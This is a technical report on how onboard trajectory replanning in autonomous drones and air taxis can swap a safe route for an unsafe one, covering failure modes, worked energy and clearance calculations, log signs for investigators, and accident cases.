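# Onboard trajectory replanning in autonomous aircraft: how a safe route can be replaced by an unsafe one, and how to guard against it

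## What onboard replanning is and what the approval of a route covers

Onboard trajectory replanning means that an aircraft's own software changes the planned path during flight. Uncrewed aircraft particularly need it because they have no pilot aboard to respond to what the plan missed, such as a storm cell, newly closed airspace, another aircraft or a battery that drains faster than expected. Delivery drones, survey drones and the electric air taxis now in development all fly from a plan prepared on the ground, which can go out of date before the aircraft lands.

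A *route* is the sequence of places the aircraft is to fly through. A *trajectory* is a route with times, speeds and altitudes, precise enough for the autopilot to fly. The *approved route* is the route that people checked and accepted before take-off, together with the assumptions under which they accepted it. The *replanner* is the software that computes a new trajectory in flight.

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a delivery multirotor (a small drone with several rotors) flies at an airspeed of 15 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² and can detect obstacles up to 60 m away. Its approved route is 6 km long, and its battery holds enough energy to fly 8 km in still air. After 2 km, it receives a report of a crane ahead.

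### The replanning loop

*Dynamic Path Planning Automation Architecture for Advanced Air Mobility* (Sharma, 2025) is a design document for NASA, the US aeronautics and space agency. It lists the loop's functions in the order they run and leaves the choice of hardware and algorithm to whoever builds the system.

The loop starts with a *trigger*, an event or the report of an event that makes the replanner act. Sharma's triggers include new weather, obstacle, airspace or traffic data from an outside provider; a reading from the aircraft's own sensors; a change of mission; and a timer that refreshes the trajectory at intervals even if nothing has happened. For the multirotor, the trigger is the crane report.

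Next the software updates the *world model*, the aircraft's stored and sensed picture of terrain, obstacles, traffic, weather and people below. In Sharma's design, the system first tests incoming data for accuracy and completeness. If the data fails, the system discards it and tells the pilot. If it passes, the system stores it and works out whether the change is likely to affect the trajectory. If not, the loop stops. Whether the data is discarded or judged irrelevant, the aircraft stays on its old trajectory, which is correct if the report was noise but wrong if it described a real crane with a garbled coordinate.

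The replanner then retrieves the inputs behind the current trajectory, changes those affected by the trigger, and constructs a *candidate trajectory*, which the aircraft has not yet adopted. The software tests whether the candidate is feasible (within the aircraft's performance and range, within the airspace rules, and clear of terrain and charted obstacles), then whether it conflicts with any known hazard, and then whether its cost is acceptable. If the candidate fails any of these tests, the replanner alters the inputs and tries again.

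As Sharma describes the cost test, the software rejects a candidate trajectory with a higher cost than the current one. This is odd, because almost any detour around a crane is longer than the straight line through it. Unless the cost function heavily penalizes flying through the crane, a literal implementation would keep rejecting the detours.

To *commit* to a candidate is to make it the trajectory that the autopilot follows. In Sharma's sequence, the candidate goes to the pilot, then to the people or systems that coordinate the aerodrome and the airspace, back to the pilot, and on to the aircraft's guidance system. A refusal at any step starts a new search. An aircraft that replans alone has fewer of these parties to ask. Its *acceptance check*, the test a candidate must pass before the aircraft commits to it, therefore has to cover what the missing parties would have checked.

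After commitment, the autopilot tracks the new trajectory, and the software compares the aircraft's position and speed with the plan. A departure from the plan triggers another replan. The replanner also stores the new trajectory and its inputs as the baseline for any later update. The baseline for the fourth replan is therefore the result of the third, and no step in the update sequence goes back to the route that people approved on the ground.

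### Strategic replanning, tactical avoidance, contingency action

An aircraft may replan the rest of its flight, its next few seconds, or only where it comes down. Designers give these jobs to different software.

*Strategic replanning* recomputes the rest of the flight but keeps the mission, so the multirotor still delivers its parcel by another route. *Tactical avoidance* deals with the next few seconds. When the sensor detects the crane's jib at 60 m, the drone brakes or sidesteps. In *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations*, Barrows, Nelson and colleagues (2025) distinguish strategic planning, which keeps the mission's objectives, from tactical planning, which suspends them for something more important, such as safety. *Detect and avoid*, the function that senses other aircraft and steers clear of them, is tactical. *Contingency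 action* abandons the mission and chooses where to end the flight.

The three hand over to one another. In Sharma's design, a tactical command makes the replanner passive. It keeps monitoring the surroundings but withholds any result it was computing and rejects proposals for a new path. The evasive manoeuvre may well leave the aircraft off its trajectory, which then triggers a strategic replan from its new position. If an update prompted by new hazard data fails, the system declares a contingency. Sharma marks the details of that use case as pending, so what the system should do next is the least developed part of the design.

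Individual parts of onboard replanning have been demonstrated. Aerospace America describes a university field test in Reno, Nevada, in which a simulated fault interrupted a preplanned survey mission and the system made an emergency landing on its own, using real-time perception.

Darrah, Frank and colleagues built a system for small drones that has elements of both strategic replanning and contingency action (*An On-Board Off-Board Framework for Online Replanning*). Before departure, a ground station loads the trajectory and performance thresholds onto the drone. In flight, onboard models estimate every 10 seconds how much flight time and power remain and how long the drone's components will last. If an estimate falls short of what the trajectory needs, or a detector finds a fault, the drone hovers while the ground station computes a new plan within limits on distance, time and power.

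The search runs on the ground because the drone's own processor needed 27.5 seconds to find a plan as good as one that a desktop computer found in 2.5 seconds, and the radio round trip adds only 2 seconds. Replanning therefore depends on the radio link. If the drone loses the link while it waits, it is left hovering on a battery that may already be too low.

In the same work, the search scored plans by the waypoints they visited. In one scenario, the highest-scoring plan succeeded in one trial out of five. A plan with one waypoint fewer succeeded in all five, but the drone got home with an average of only 7 seconds left before failure. Dropping one more waypoint left a margin of about 28 seconds. If the score rewards waypoints and safety is represented only by a limit, the search will tend to choose plans close to that limit.

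### NASA's flight test of a strategic replanner

NASA has been developing a strategic replanner, the Autonomous Operations Planner, since the late 1990s, first for airliners and more recently for air taxis. In October 2023 it flew on a Sikorsky research helicopter, with a second helicopter as the intruder and up to 330 virtual aircraft as surrounding traffic. Nelson, Ballin and colleagues explain in *Designing a Flight Test of a Flight Path Management System* that the team took a model of future air-taxi traffic around Dallas/Fort Worth and moved it to Long Island Sound. They also switched off the planner's own tactical avoidance to test only the strategic layer. Both helicopters had pilots, and the planner could only advise. The aircraft committed to a candidate route only after a research pilot selected it on a tablet, so the test provides little evidence about software that commits to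 a route without human approval.

The timings come from *An Experimental System for Strategic Flight Path Management in Advanced Air Mobility*, by Karr, Sturdy and colleagues. Every 3 seconds the planner checked for conflicts, normally up to 3 minutes ahead. A conflict was a predicted entry into hazardous airspace or a predicted loss of separation from another aircraft, where the minimum separation was 1,500 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically. When the planner found a conflict, it ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly generates new candidate trajectories from earlier ones and keeps the better ones. A candidate could not create a new conflict within 6 minutes. It also had to leave the first 40 seconds of the current trajectory unchanged. This period, which the team called the freeze horizon, gave the pilot time to decide.

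The planner typically produced its first full set of candidates 8.8 seconds after detecting the conflict, and never took longer than 12.1 seconds. In earlier simulations with about 150 aircraft, the search sometimes ran for 20 seconds or more, exceeded its time limit and lost whatever it had computed. The team fixed this by spreading the work over parallel threads.

The helicopter had little trouble following its planned route. In most runs it stayed within 10 feet of the planned line and within a second of the planned time. The problems arose earlier, between searching for a route and committing to it, as two episodes show.

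In some test points the team gave the helicopter a new arrival time. By design, the arrival time was the only thing wrong with the old trajectory. The planner changed the speed to meet the new time, but the team had not yet added the step that would check the new trajectory against other traffic. Some of these speed changes put the helicopter in conflict with the intruder as soon as the pilot accepted them. The team knew of the defect and told pilots to wait for a second advisory that would resolve the conflict. In one run no second advisory came, because the predicted loss of separation was less than 40 seconds away and the freeze horizon barred any manoeuvre before then. Nobody was in danger, since the encounters had safe distances built in.

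In the other episode, the candidate was sound when the planner offered it but had expired by the time of commitment. It arrived 34 seconds before the first turn was due. The pilot's acceptance reached the planner about 11 seconds after that turn should have begun, and the helicopter ended up 432.5 feet off the planned line, when the allowed deviation was 150 feet.

Barrows and colleagues report that the planner met every performance criterion in airspace with some restricted areas, but did less well inside narrow corridors, where it had less room to manoeuvre. They also expect that a conflict-free plan before departure, backed up by detect and avoid in the air, will not be enough for dense city traffic. That forecast may be right, but such traffic does not exist yet.

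Karr and colleagues also found that, as the planner kept re-predicting every aircraft's trajectory, the conflicts in two runs repeatedly appeared and disappeared or changed location. They therefore propose that aircraft treat the trajectories they share as contracts, binding until revoked. On that view, an aircraft that commits to a new trajectory also revokes a contract that nearby aircraft had relied on in planning their own routes.

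### What a pre-flight approval covers

Approving a route involves separate checks, each based on its own assumption about the world. The legal form of the approval varies by country and type of operation, but the checks are much the same.

| Check before flight | Question | Assumption that can fail in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and obstacles | Does the trajectory clear the ground and every charted obstacle? | The chart is current, and nobody has put up a crane |
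| Airspace limits | Is this airspace open to this aircraft at these times? | No new closure; the flight is on schedule |
| People below | How many people could a falling aircraft hit? | People are where the population data puts them |
| Other traffic | Does the trajectory keep its distance from known flights? | The others fly the trajectories they shared |
| Energy | Does the battery last to the destination with a reserve? | The wind matches the forecast; the battery is healthy |
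| Landing sites | Can the aircraft reach a safe place to come down? | The site stays clear and within range |
| Radio and navigation coverage | Do the control link and the position fix hold along the whole line? | Signals at this height, between these buildings, are as surveyed |

Sharma's pre-flight sequence handles most of the physical items. The planning system collects data on aerodromes, airspace, atmosphere, obstacles and traffic and tests it for timeliness, relevance and completeness. It then builds a trajectory and runs the feasibility, hazard and cost tests on it, after which a human flight planner, the coordinators and the pilot can each object. In flight, the software keeps monitoring two of the assumptions directly. It compares energy use with a planned profile and checks that the intended emergency landing site is still usable. The use cases for data that arrives in flight call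 for accuracy and completeness but do not mention timeliness.

The risk to people on the ground should be checked separately, because a search for clear air can route a drone over a busy street, which is no obstacle to an aircraft 60 m above it. Tools for this part of the check are still under development. In 2025, NASA reported on tests of software to assess drone safety over cities, as part of a push for better pre-flight planning.

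All seven checks have the same logical form. Write $S(T, A)$ for the statement that trajectory $T$ is acceptably safe provided the assumptions $A$ hold. The approval establishes only $S(T_0, A_0)$, where $T_0$ is the approved trajectory and $A_0$ is the set of assumptions under which it was approved. When the multirotor flies around the crane, it follows a different trajectory $T_1$, which passes over different roofs at different times and at a different distance from the nearest landing site, so the approval of $T_0$ does not cover it. This is true even where the two trajectories are only a street apart, because one may pass over a canal and the other over a school.

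The approval can also lapse for the old trajectory. If the crane is real and stands on the route, $A_0$ is false and $S(T_0, A_0)$ is no longer useful, even though the aircraft is still on its approved route. So neither staying on that route nor taking the one the replanner has just computed is a safe default. The aircraft needs $S(T_1, A_1)$, a new trajectory judged under the assumptions that hold now, and it has to get this in seconds, with the sensors and computing power on board or at the far end of a radio link.

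### Four outcomes of a replan

Whether a replan helped depends on two facts: whether the old route was still safe, and whether the new one is.

| | New route safe | New route unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old route safe** | A needless change, at worst a waste of time and energy | A safe route given up for an unsafe one |
| **Old route unsafe** | Replanning does its job | One danger exchanged for another |

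"Safe" here means safe in the real world, not according to the world model. The aircraft cannot tell which cell it is in. Suppose the crane stands well to one side of the route, but the report gives the wrong position for it. The old route is safe, but the world model marks it as blocked, so the replanner sends the drone on a detour. If the detour is clear, the customer waits a little longer. If the detour runs into a headwind and the battery cannot cover the extra demand, the aircraft comes down at an unplanned location, when it would have completed the flight normally on the old route.

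This report is about the hazard in the top-right cell, where the software replaces a safe route with an unsafe one. This hazard creates *induced risk*, the risk of accidents that would not have happened if the automation had left the route alone. The bottom-right cell is part of *unresolved risk*, the risk of accidents that would have happened anyway and that the automation failed to prevent. Unresolved risk also includes a case that the table omits because no replan takes place. In that case the crane is real, but the software discards the report or finds no acceptable candidate, and the drone keeps flying towards the crane.

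Removing the replanner eliminates induced risk, but every accident it would have prevented becomes an unresolved risk again. A cautious acceptance check involves the same trade-off to a lesser degree. If it rejects a good detour round a real crane, the multirotor is left with a route that is no longer safe and 4 km still to fly.

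## How a new route comes to be less safe than the one it replaces

Every stage of the replanning loop can fail in its own way, from the trigger to the autopilot's tracking of the new trajectory. Some of these failures are faults. Others result from reasonable design choices, usually made to save computing time, and in those cases the aircraft replaces a safe route with an unsafe one even though every component works as designed. Most failures should leave signs in the flight log, but these signs are inferred from how each failure works, so an investigator should treat them as leads rather than proof.

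### The trigger is false, stale or spoofed

The report that sets off a replan may have been wrong from the start, or it may be out of date, for example if it describes a crane that left the site two days ago. Onboard sensors produce stale obstacles too. *Flying through cluttered and dynamic environments with LiDAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes "ghosting", in which laser returns from a moving object stay in the map after the object has gone, leaving a false obstacle in empty air. The paper's system keeps moving objects in a separate map layer and redraws that layer at each new prediction.

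An attacker can also cause this deliberately. According to Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, subtle changes to the input of a drone's machine-learned sensing can make the drone swerve around obstacles that are not there. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues on falsified camera images, which can add or remove objects without access to the drone's internal systems. The operator may not notice, because the video sent to the ground is also false.

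Satellite positions are also open to attack. Civil GPS signals carry no encryption, and Shrestha and colleagues note that a slightly stronger false signal is enough to replace the real one. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models an attacker who shifts the drone's computed position directly away from the nearest obstacle, along the unit vector

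$$u = \frac{P - P_{\text{obs}}}{\lVert P - P_{\text{obs}} \rVert},$$

where $P$ is the drone's true position and $P_{\text{obs}}$ the obstacle's. In that model obstacles repel the drone with a force that weakens with distance, so a falsely large distance weakens the avoidance. The attacker switches the shift on only near obstacles, to stay hidden.

Suppose the multirotor's route passes 20 m from the crane and an attacker shifts the aircraft's computed position 8 m away from the crane. The autopilot corrects an error that does not exist and brings the multirotor to within 12 m of the crane. The world model still shows 20 m, so the aircraft does not replan when it needs to.

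False traffic can also trigger replanning. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists two relevant, established categories of attack: attacks on ADS-B, the radio broadcast in which aircraft report their positions, and collisions induced through TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry.

In the log, a false obstacle tends to appear in only one data source, even after the aircraft has come close enough for its other sensors to detect a real one. A stale report shows a long gap between when the observation was made and when the aircraft committed to the new route. Under satellite spoofing, the satellite position drifts away from the position calculated from the accelerometers and gyroscopes, although an attacker who shifts it slowly can keep the difference small enough to pass for normal error.

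### The world model leaves things out, or counts unseen space as free

An onboard map typically divides the air into small cells and marks each one free, occupied or unknown, so the planner needs a rule for the unknown cells. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a planner for small drones flying without a prior map, describes two simple ones. An optimistic planner treats unknown cells as free, which is fast but sometimes ends in a collision. A pessimistic planner treats them as occupied, which keeps the drone in space it has already seen but may trap it in a dead end.

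Some recent planners deliberately send the trajectory into unseen space. In *MMH-Planner*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) plan up to 5 seconds ahead at a top speed of 3 m/s, which is 15 m. The sensor in their simulations reached 4.5 m, so more than two thirds of a full-length trajectory could lie in space the drone had never observed. They concede that the method "cannot guarantee trajectory safety within unknown areas". In return, the drone replans less often, because it need not do so each time a little more empty space comes into view. If a new obstacle appears on the trajectory, an emergency mode replans at once.

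The danger depends on whether the drone can stop within the space it can see. Braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$. If Zhao and colleagues' drone can brake at its acceleration limit of 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop from top speed, about half its sensor range. The delivery multirotor needs 37.5 m of its 60 m range, which leaves 22.5 m, or 1.5 seconds of flight, for everything between first detection and the start of braking. A trajectory that runs 5 seconds ahead covers 75 m. The last 15 m are unseen, but the drone can still stop before reaching them.

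That argument fails when the sensor misses something within its range. Zhang and colleagues mounted a common laser scanner on one of their drones so that it covered about 52° above the horizontal but only 7° below, which leaves out much of the air the drone descends into. A multirotor also tilts to accelerate, which turns the sensor away from the direction of flight. In one simulated corridor, a drone using a rival planner hit an obstacle before it had turned its camera towards it.

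Software settings can further reduce how far ahead the aircraft looks. One avoidance method in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, searches for open directions up to a distance that the user sets and ignores obstacles beyond it, according to ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Bendy Ruler*. If the user sets this distance to 15 m on the delivery multirotor, the drone won't start to avoid the crane until it is too close to stop.

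*MMH-Planner* checks for clear space by sampling points along a straight line towards the goal, as far as the sensor reaches, for obstacles and narrow gaps. If the line is clear, the planner switches to a fast mode with no obstacle constraint. The resulting curve can depart from that line, particularly if the drone is moving sideways when the search begins.

Moving objects are harder to map because the planner needs their future positions. Wu and colleagues' system predicts that an object will either keep its velocity or fall freely. It needs at least three detections to make a prediction, and it deletes an object's predicted path if the object goes undetected for a set period, such as 1 second. With that setting, a cyclist hidden behind a van for 2 seconds disappears from the map, and the replanner may then choose a low-altitude path through the place where the cyclist reappears.

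Treating everything unseen as occupied can slow a flight so much that, on a tight battery, it becomes more dangerous than a faster one. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated corridor, a cautious planner that stopped to look before entering unseen space took 74.5 seconds, while *FLAP* took 40.2 seconds.

If an aircraft first detects an obstacle at much less than the sensor's full range and brakes hard soon after, this suggests that its trajectory led into space the sensor had not yet seen. To confirm this, an investigator needs the map as it was when the aircraft committed to the trajectory. A log that keeps only the final map doesn't help much, because the sensor has since filled in the cells that were unknown when the planner used them.

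### The replanner enforces fewer constraints than the approval did

Let $F_0$ be the set of routes that satisfy every check in the pre-flight approval, and $F_1$ the set that satisfies the replanner's checks. If the replanner applies only some of the approval's checks, and applies those in the same way, then $F_0$ lies inside $F_1$ and

$$\min_{F_1} \text{cost} \le \min_{F_0} \text{cost}.$$

Whenever the replanner finds a route with a strictly lower objective value than every route in $F_0$, that route breaks at least one of the missing constraints. A better search makes this problem worse because it is more likely to find such a route, which the approval would have ruled out.

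For the multirotor, the missing constraint might be the number of people below. Without population data, its replanner may choose the shortest clear route around the crane even if that route crosses a school playground.

Designers sometimes drop constraints knowingly. Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2025), in *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a drone that hands tools to a worker on a power line. They wrote the mission's requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "always stay out of this region". Before the flight, a planner spends about 11 minutes finding a trajectory that meets all the requirements. In flight, the replanner is allowed 0.4 seconds and enforces only three of them: the drone must stay inside the workspace, avoid obstacles and not approach the worker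 from behind. It doesn't enforce the 0.4 m/s limit on approach speed or the rules on visibility and approach direction, and it gives energy use a lower priority.

Silano and colleagues argue that enforcing the full list would slow the recovery, and that the drone soon rejoins its original trajectory, where the list applies again. This is reasonable for a recovery that lasts a few seconds, but it would not hold for a strategic replanner, whose new route may replace the rest of the flight. The line between safety and comfort is also open to question, because a drone that arrives fast and from an unexpected side is more than a discomfort to someone working at the top of a pylon.

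A planner can also keep a constraint but weaken it. A *hard* constraint rules out any trajectory that violates it, while a *soft* constraint adds a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Wu and colleagues treat static obstacles as hard constraints and moving ones as soft. Their optimizer trades distance from a moving object against closeness to a reference path, and their method for solving the problem quickly requires the path to have the larger weight. In their flights, the weights were 200 for the path and 20 for the moving object. The reference path already avoids the object's predicted positions, so this works as long as the predictions hold. The emergency mode in *MMH-Planner* makes every constraint soft, including the drone's own limits on speed and acceleration. Zhao and colleagues consider some violation of those limits acceptable in an emergency.

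This failure may leave no sign in the aircraft's log, because the new route passed every test the software ran. To find it, an investigator has to apply the full set of checks used to approve the original route to the new one. For the multirotor, those checks would show the number of people under the flight path jumping just after the aircraft commits to the new route.

### The search stops early or checks too little

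Planners have limited time to find a new route. *Variable Time-Step MPC for Agile Multi-Rotor UAV Interception of Dynamic Targets* (2025) gives its optimizer 85% of the replanning period and leaves the other 15% for the rest of the onboard software. If an optimizer runs out of time, it may return nothing, and the aircraft stays on its current route even though that route's safety is now in doubt. It may instead return the best trajectory found so far. For the multirotor, that path could go round the correct side of the crane but pass 4 m from the jib, because the search ended before reaching the required 10 m clearance.

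A search can also fail to find any solution. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the sensor's vertical view almost to a flat plane, some optimizations failed, the drone made emergency stops, and 4 of 10 flights did not reach the goal.

Even a search that finishes may have checked a route only at isolated points. *HARP* (2026) describes a planner for a drone that takes over the tracking of a target from another drone. The planner samples each candidate trajectory at set intervals of time, distance and turn angle, and tests the clearance at every sample. The paper states that these tests "do not provide a continuous-time guarantee" for the path the drone actually flies.

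The size of the gap is easy to work out for straight segments. Suppose two neighbouring samples are a distance $d$ apart and each is at least $r$ from every obstacle. Halfway between them, the clearance can fall to

$$\sqrt{r^2 - \frac{d^2}{4}}.$$

If the required clearance $r$ is 5 m and the multirotor's software samples every half second at 15 m/s, then $d$ is 7.5 m and the true clearance may be as little as 3.3 m. If it samples once a second, $d$ is 15 m, which is more than $2r$, and the formula no longer guarantees any clearance. The drone could fly straight into the crane's hoist rope even though both neighbouring samples were at least 5 m from it. A planner that checks only waypoints, which may be hundreds of metres apart, has the same weakness on a larger scale.

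Computation times that cluster just below the limit strongly suggest that the optimizer ran out of time. Many optimizers also log a status code showing whether the search finished or was interrupted. To check whether the planner missed a low clearance between sample points, the investigator recomputes the clearance along the continuous path and compares it with the logged value.

### The aircraft cannot follow the trajectory in the actual wind

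The clearance check applies to the planned line, so it no longer covers the aircraft's position if wind pushes the aircraft off that line. Silano and colleagues name wind gusts, hardware faults and battery degradation as causes of such departures. Their simulated drone compares its position with the plan every half second and replans when it is more than 1 m off.

A tailwind of 3 m/s, a fifth of the multirotor's airspeed, raises its ground speed from the planned 15 m/s to 18 m/s. Suppose the drone can turn and brake at up to 3 m/s². A turn with a radius of 75 m needs all of that at the planned speed but 4.3 m/s² in the tailwind, so the drone runs wide. Its stopping distance also grows from 37.5 m to 54 m. This leaves a margin of only 6 m within the 60 m sensor range, which the drone covers in a third of a second.

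#### The energy calculation

Wind also changes how far the battery will take the aircraft. At a constant airspeed $V$, the motors draw roughly constant power, so the energy for a trip is proportional to its duration. With a headwind $w$, the drone covers the ground at $V - w$, and a trip of length $L$ costs

$$E = L \cdot \frac{V}{V - w},$$

where the unit of energy is the amount that the drone uses to fly 1 km in still air. For the multirotor in a 3 m/s headwind the factor is 15/12, or 1.25.

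When the crane report arrives, the drone has flown 2 km in still air and has 6 of its original 8 units of energy left. The customer is 4 km away on the old route. The replanner proposes a detour that makes the remaining distance 5.5 km, and a 3 m/s headwind has set in.

| Remaining route | Length | Cost in still air | Cost in headwind | Margin in headwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | 4 km | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
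| Detour | 5.5 km | 5.5 | 6.9 | −0.9 |

If the replanner uses the still-air figure, it accepts the detour with half a unit to spare. In the actual wind, the battery runs out after 4.8 km, 700 m short of the customer. If the crane report was false, the drone gave up a route it could have completed. If the report was true, the old route was also unsafe, and the drone avoids a collision but still runs out of battery.

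The old route can tolerate a headwind of up to 5 m/s before it needs 6 units of energy, while the detour can tolerate only 1.25 m/s. The extra 1.5 km therefore reduces the tolerable headwind by three quarters, which a comparison of still-air distances does not show. The calculation leaves out any landing reserve, so a real operator would reach the limit at a lower headwind.

A wind problem appears in the log as ground speed that stays below the planned value while airspeed is normal. Energy use per kilometre rises by the same factor, and the predicted charge on arrival falls steadily instead of staying level. Running wide in turns, always towards the downwind side, is also a sign of wind.

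### The handover goes wrong because the aircraft has moved

An aircraft keeps moving while its planner works, so it may have passed the new route's starting point by the time the route is ready. One solution is to plan from the aircraft's present state and finish before it has moved far enough to matter. *Primitive-Planner* (2025) does this ten times a second. In its simulations the top speed was 3 m/s, so the drone moved at most 30 cm per cycle.

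Another approach is to start the new trajectory from a point on the old one that the aircraft will reach when the new one is ready. *FLAP* places this point ahead of the drone by the expected computing time, and the switch is smooth if the planner finishes within that time. This leaves no allowance for a slow search. Silano and colleagues instead use the longest computing time they expect, which they estimate by running the optimization under many different conditions.

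A late start can be expensive. Suppose the multirotor's new trajectory begins from its present position and turns away from the crane after 5 m. If the computation takes 0.4 seconds, the drone has flown 6 m by the time the trajectory arrives and is already past the start of the turn. It turns late and passes closer to the crane than the checked path did. The delays reported for different systems correspond to very different distances at the multirotor's speed:

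| Source of delay | Delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, planning and control in Wu and colleagues' drone | 0.0115 s | 0.2 m |
| One planning cycle of *Primitive-Planner* | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Computing allowance in Silano and colleagues' simulation | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| Radio round trip in Darrah and colleagues' system | 2 s | 30 m |
| Typical search in NASA's helicopter test | 8.8 s | 132 m |

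Darrah and colleagues' drone hovers while it waits, so it does not cover that distance. Only a tactical planner has to finish within the 1.5 seconds the multirotor has after first detecting an obstacle.

Published delays may also be too low for setting a handover time, which must account for the whole delay from the sensor reading to the aircraft's response. *Muninn* (2026), a method for speeding up a type of machine-learned planner, times only the computation on its drone. This is fair for comparing planners, but it leaves out radio transmission and the low-level controller's work.

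Starting the new plan from a future point also has a weakness, because the aircraft must follow the old trajectory until the handover. For this stretch, *LOONG* (2026), a planner for fast flight among obstacles, relies on a corridor of free space computed in the previous cycle. If an obstacle enters the corridor after that, the new plan cannot change the aircraft's path until the handover. Allowing more time for computing lengthens this stretch.

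*LOONG* also reports that keeping only the first step of each plan inside the safe corridor weakened obstacle avoidance. In theory this should have been enough, because the controller recalculates so often that it carries out only that first step. The controller now constrains several steps ahead.

A bad handover between trajectories makes the autopilot's target position or velocity jump at the moment of the switch. Tracing the cause requires separate timestamps in the log for the state the planner started from, the end of the search, and the switch.

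### The new route removes a way out

Two routes can be equally clear of obstacles but differ in where the aircraft can land if something fails. The multirotor's approved route might follow a river with open fields on one bank, where the drone could land at almost any point, while a detour over a railway yard and a dense housing estate has nowhere to land. This difference matters only if a motor fails or the battery runs low, and a planner that minimizes distance does not account for it.

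Returning to base is also a way out, and it has an expiry point. When the crane report arrives, the 2 km flight home would cost only 1.7 units, since the headwind becomes a tailwind. If the drone flies $x$ km along the detour and then turns back, it needs

$$1.25x + \frac{15}{18}(x + 2) \le 6,$$

which gives $x \le 2.08$ km. At a ground speed of 12 m/s the drone passes that point in just under 3 minutes. Suppose that the software notices the energy shortage only after 2.5 km. The drone then has 2.9 units left, while the customer and the base would each cost 3.75. It can reach neither. On the old route the drone would also have lost the option of returning at 2.08 km, but there it could have reached the customer.

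Some planners compute a backup trajectory for this situation, which stays in space that the sensor has already found to be free. Zhang and colleagues found in simulation that a backup may not lead anywhere useful. One drone tried to climb past an overhead obstacle but kept reverting to a backup that barely moved it, and it remained stuck underneath. Another planner produced no valid backup because the space above the drone was outside the sensor's view. Those dead ends are a few metres across, but a drone with no reachable landing site is similarly stuck on a larger scale, and it can hover only until its battery is empty.

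When the aircraft commits to the new route, nothing about its behaviour looks unusual. An investigator can see the added risk only by calculating, for each point of the flight, which landing sites the aircraft could still have reached with the energy it had. The number of reachable sites drops after the replan, sometimes long before a failure makes the aircraft need one.

### Two controllers give conflicting commands

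The replanner is rarely the only thing that can steer the aircraft. ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance using Dijkstra's with BendyRuler* describes a mode that combines two planning methods. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, plans a route around the fences on the map. When a sensor detects an obstacle, navigation switches to BendyRuler, which probes for open directions, then switches back when no obstacle is in view nearby.

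A rule like this can produce a loop. Suppose the drone turns right to avoid the crane, which then leaves the forward sensor's view. If the software has not stored the crane's position, the drone returns to the shortest path, which leads left towards the crane. The crane comes back into view and the drone turns right again. Each command is correct given what the sensor shows at the time.

Switching of this kind also occurs within a single planner. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated drone whose main trajectory tended to go left around an obstacle while its backup went right, so the drone flew almost continuously on the backup. Zhao and colleagues report that EGO-Planner, a well-known planner for small drones, steers the drone back towards its original path after it avoids each obstacle. The drone therefore weaves around that path, which uses extra time and energy.

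Replanning less often can reduce overshoot. In simulations from *High-level spatial Dubins airplane-based reference smoothing with low-level geometric tracking* (2026), a quadrotor overshot its path when one version of its planner looked only a short distance ahead and computed a new reference at every time step. The overshoot shrank when the planner kept each reference for two time steps.

Switching back and forth between routes wastes the multirotor's energy. In the headwind, the old route leaves a margin of 1 unit. If weaving about draws power at the cruising rate, the drone uses up that margin in 67 seconds without getting any closer to the customer.

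Conflicts between the replanner and the detect-and-avoid system can be more abrupt. If the replanner commits to a climb over a restricted area just as detect and avoid orders a descent to miss a helicopter, the result depends on which command reaches the autopilot last, unless the design gives one of them priority. Sharma's design gives priority to the tactical command.

Two aircraft can also replan into each other's path. When two drones meet head-on and both move to the same side, each has checked its new path against a trajectory the other has just abandoned. Both then replan, and if they run the same software with the same delay, they may move to the same side again.

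A misleading display can lead a remote pilot to undo a safe change of route. In ArduPilot, the code that reports the bearing to the destination ignores any temporary target set by the avoidance software, according to the comments in the source file *AC WPNav OA*. A pilot whose display uses that value sees a bearing to the customer while the drone heads somewhere else. The pilot could reasonably take this for a navigation fault and steer the drone back to its original line, which may take it towards the crane.

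The clearest sign of conflict is repetition, such as headings that reverse every few seconds, several route commitments within a minute, or a navigation mode that keeps alternating while the distance to the destination hardly changes. An ArduPilot aircraft's reported bearing will not show the detour, so the investigator also needs a record of the temporary targets and every pilot command, all timestamped from the same clock.

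## What the accident record shows

Public accident reports contain few clear examples of an aircraft leaving a safe route for an unsafe one. The closest is a staged test in Oregon in February 2025, in which a delivery drone descended to avoid another drone and hit a cart. More often, the aircraft stayed on a route it should have left, or its software had the wrong value for its height or position. In several cases, there is too little public evidence to tell which of these happened.

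Most of the official evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and determines their probable cause, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the operators. Most of the cases involve the MK30, Amazon's current delivery drone, which takes off vertically on six propellers and cruises on wings. According to an FAA decision on Amazon's Texas service, the drone normally follows a predefined route, drops its package from about 13 feet, and touches the ground away from its base only in a *safe contingent landing*.

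This landing is the MK30's contingency action. According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, unexpected weather, an obstacle, other air traffic or, rarely, several simultaneous system failures can trigger it. The drone then switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear place to land.

| Event | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing CV2, Beeville, Texas, June 2019 | Drifted off course in a crosswind, then cut its own power at a boundary | Control fault that the contingency actions did not correct |
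| Amazon MK27-2, Pendleton, Oregon, November 2023 | Ran out of battery during an urgent landing | Not known |
| Two MK30s, Pendleton, December 2024 | Cut power in mid-air | Sensing fault |
| MK30, Pendleton, February 2025 | Descended away from a drone and hit a cart | Contingency action that made things worse |
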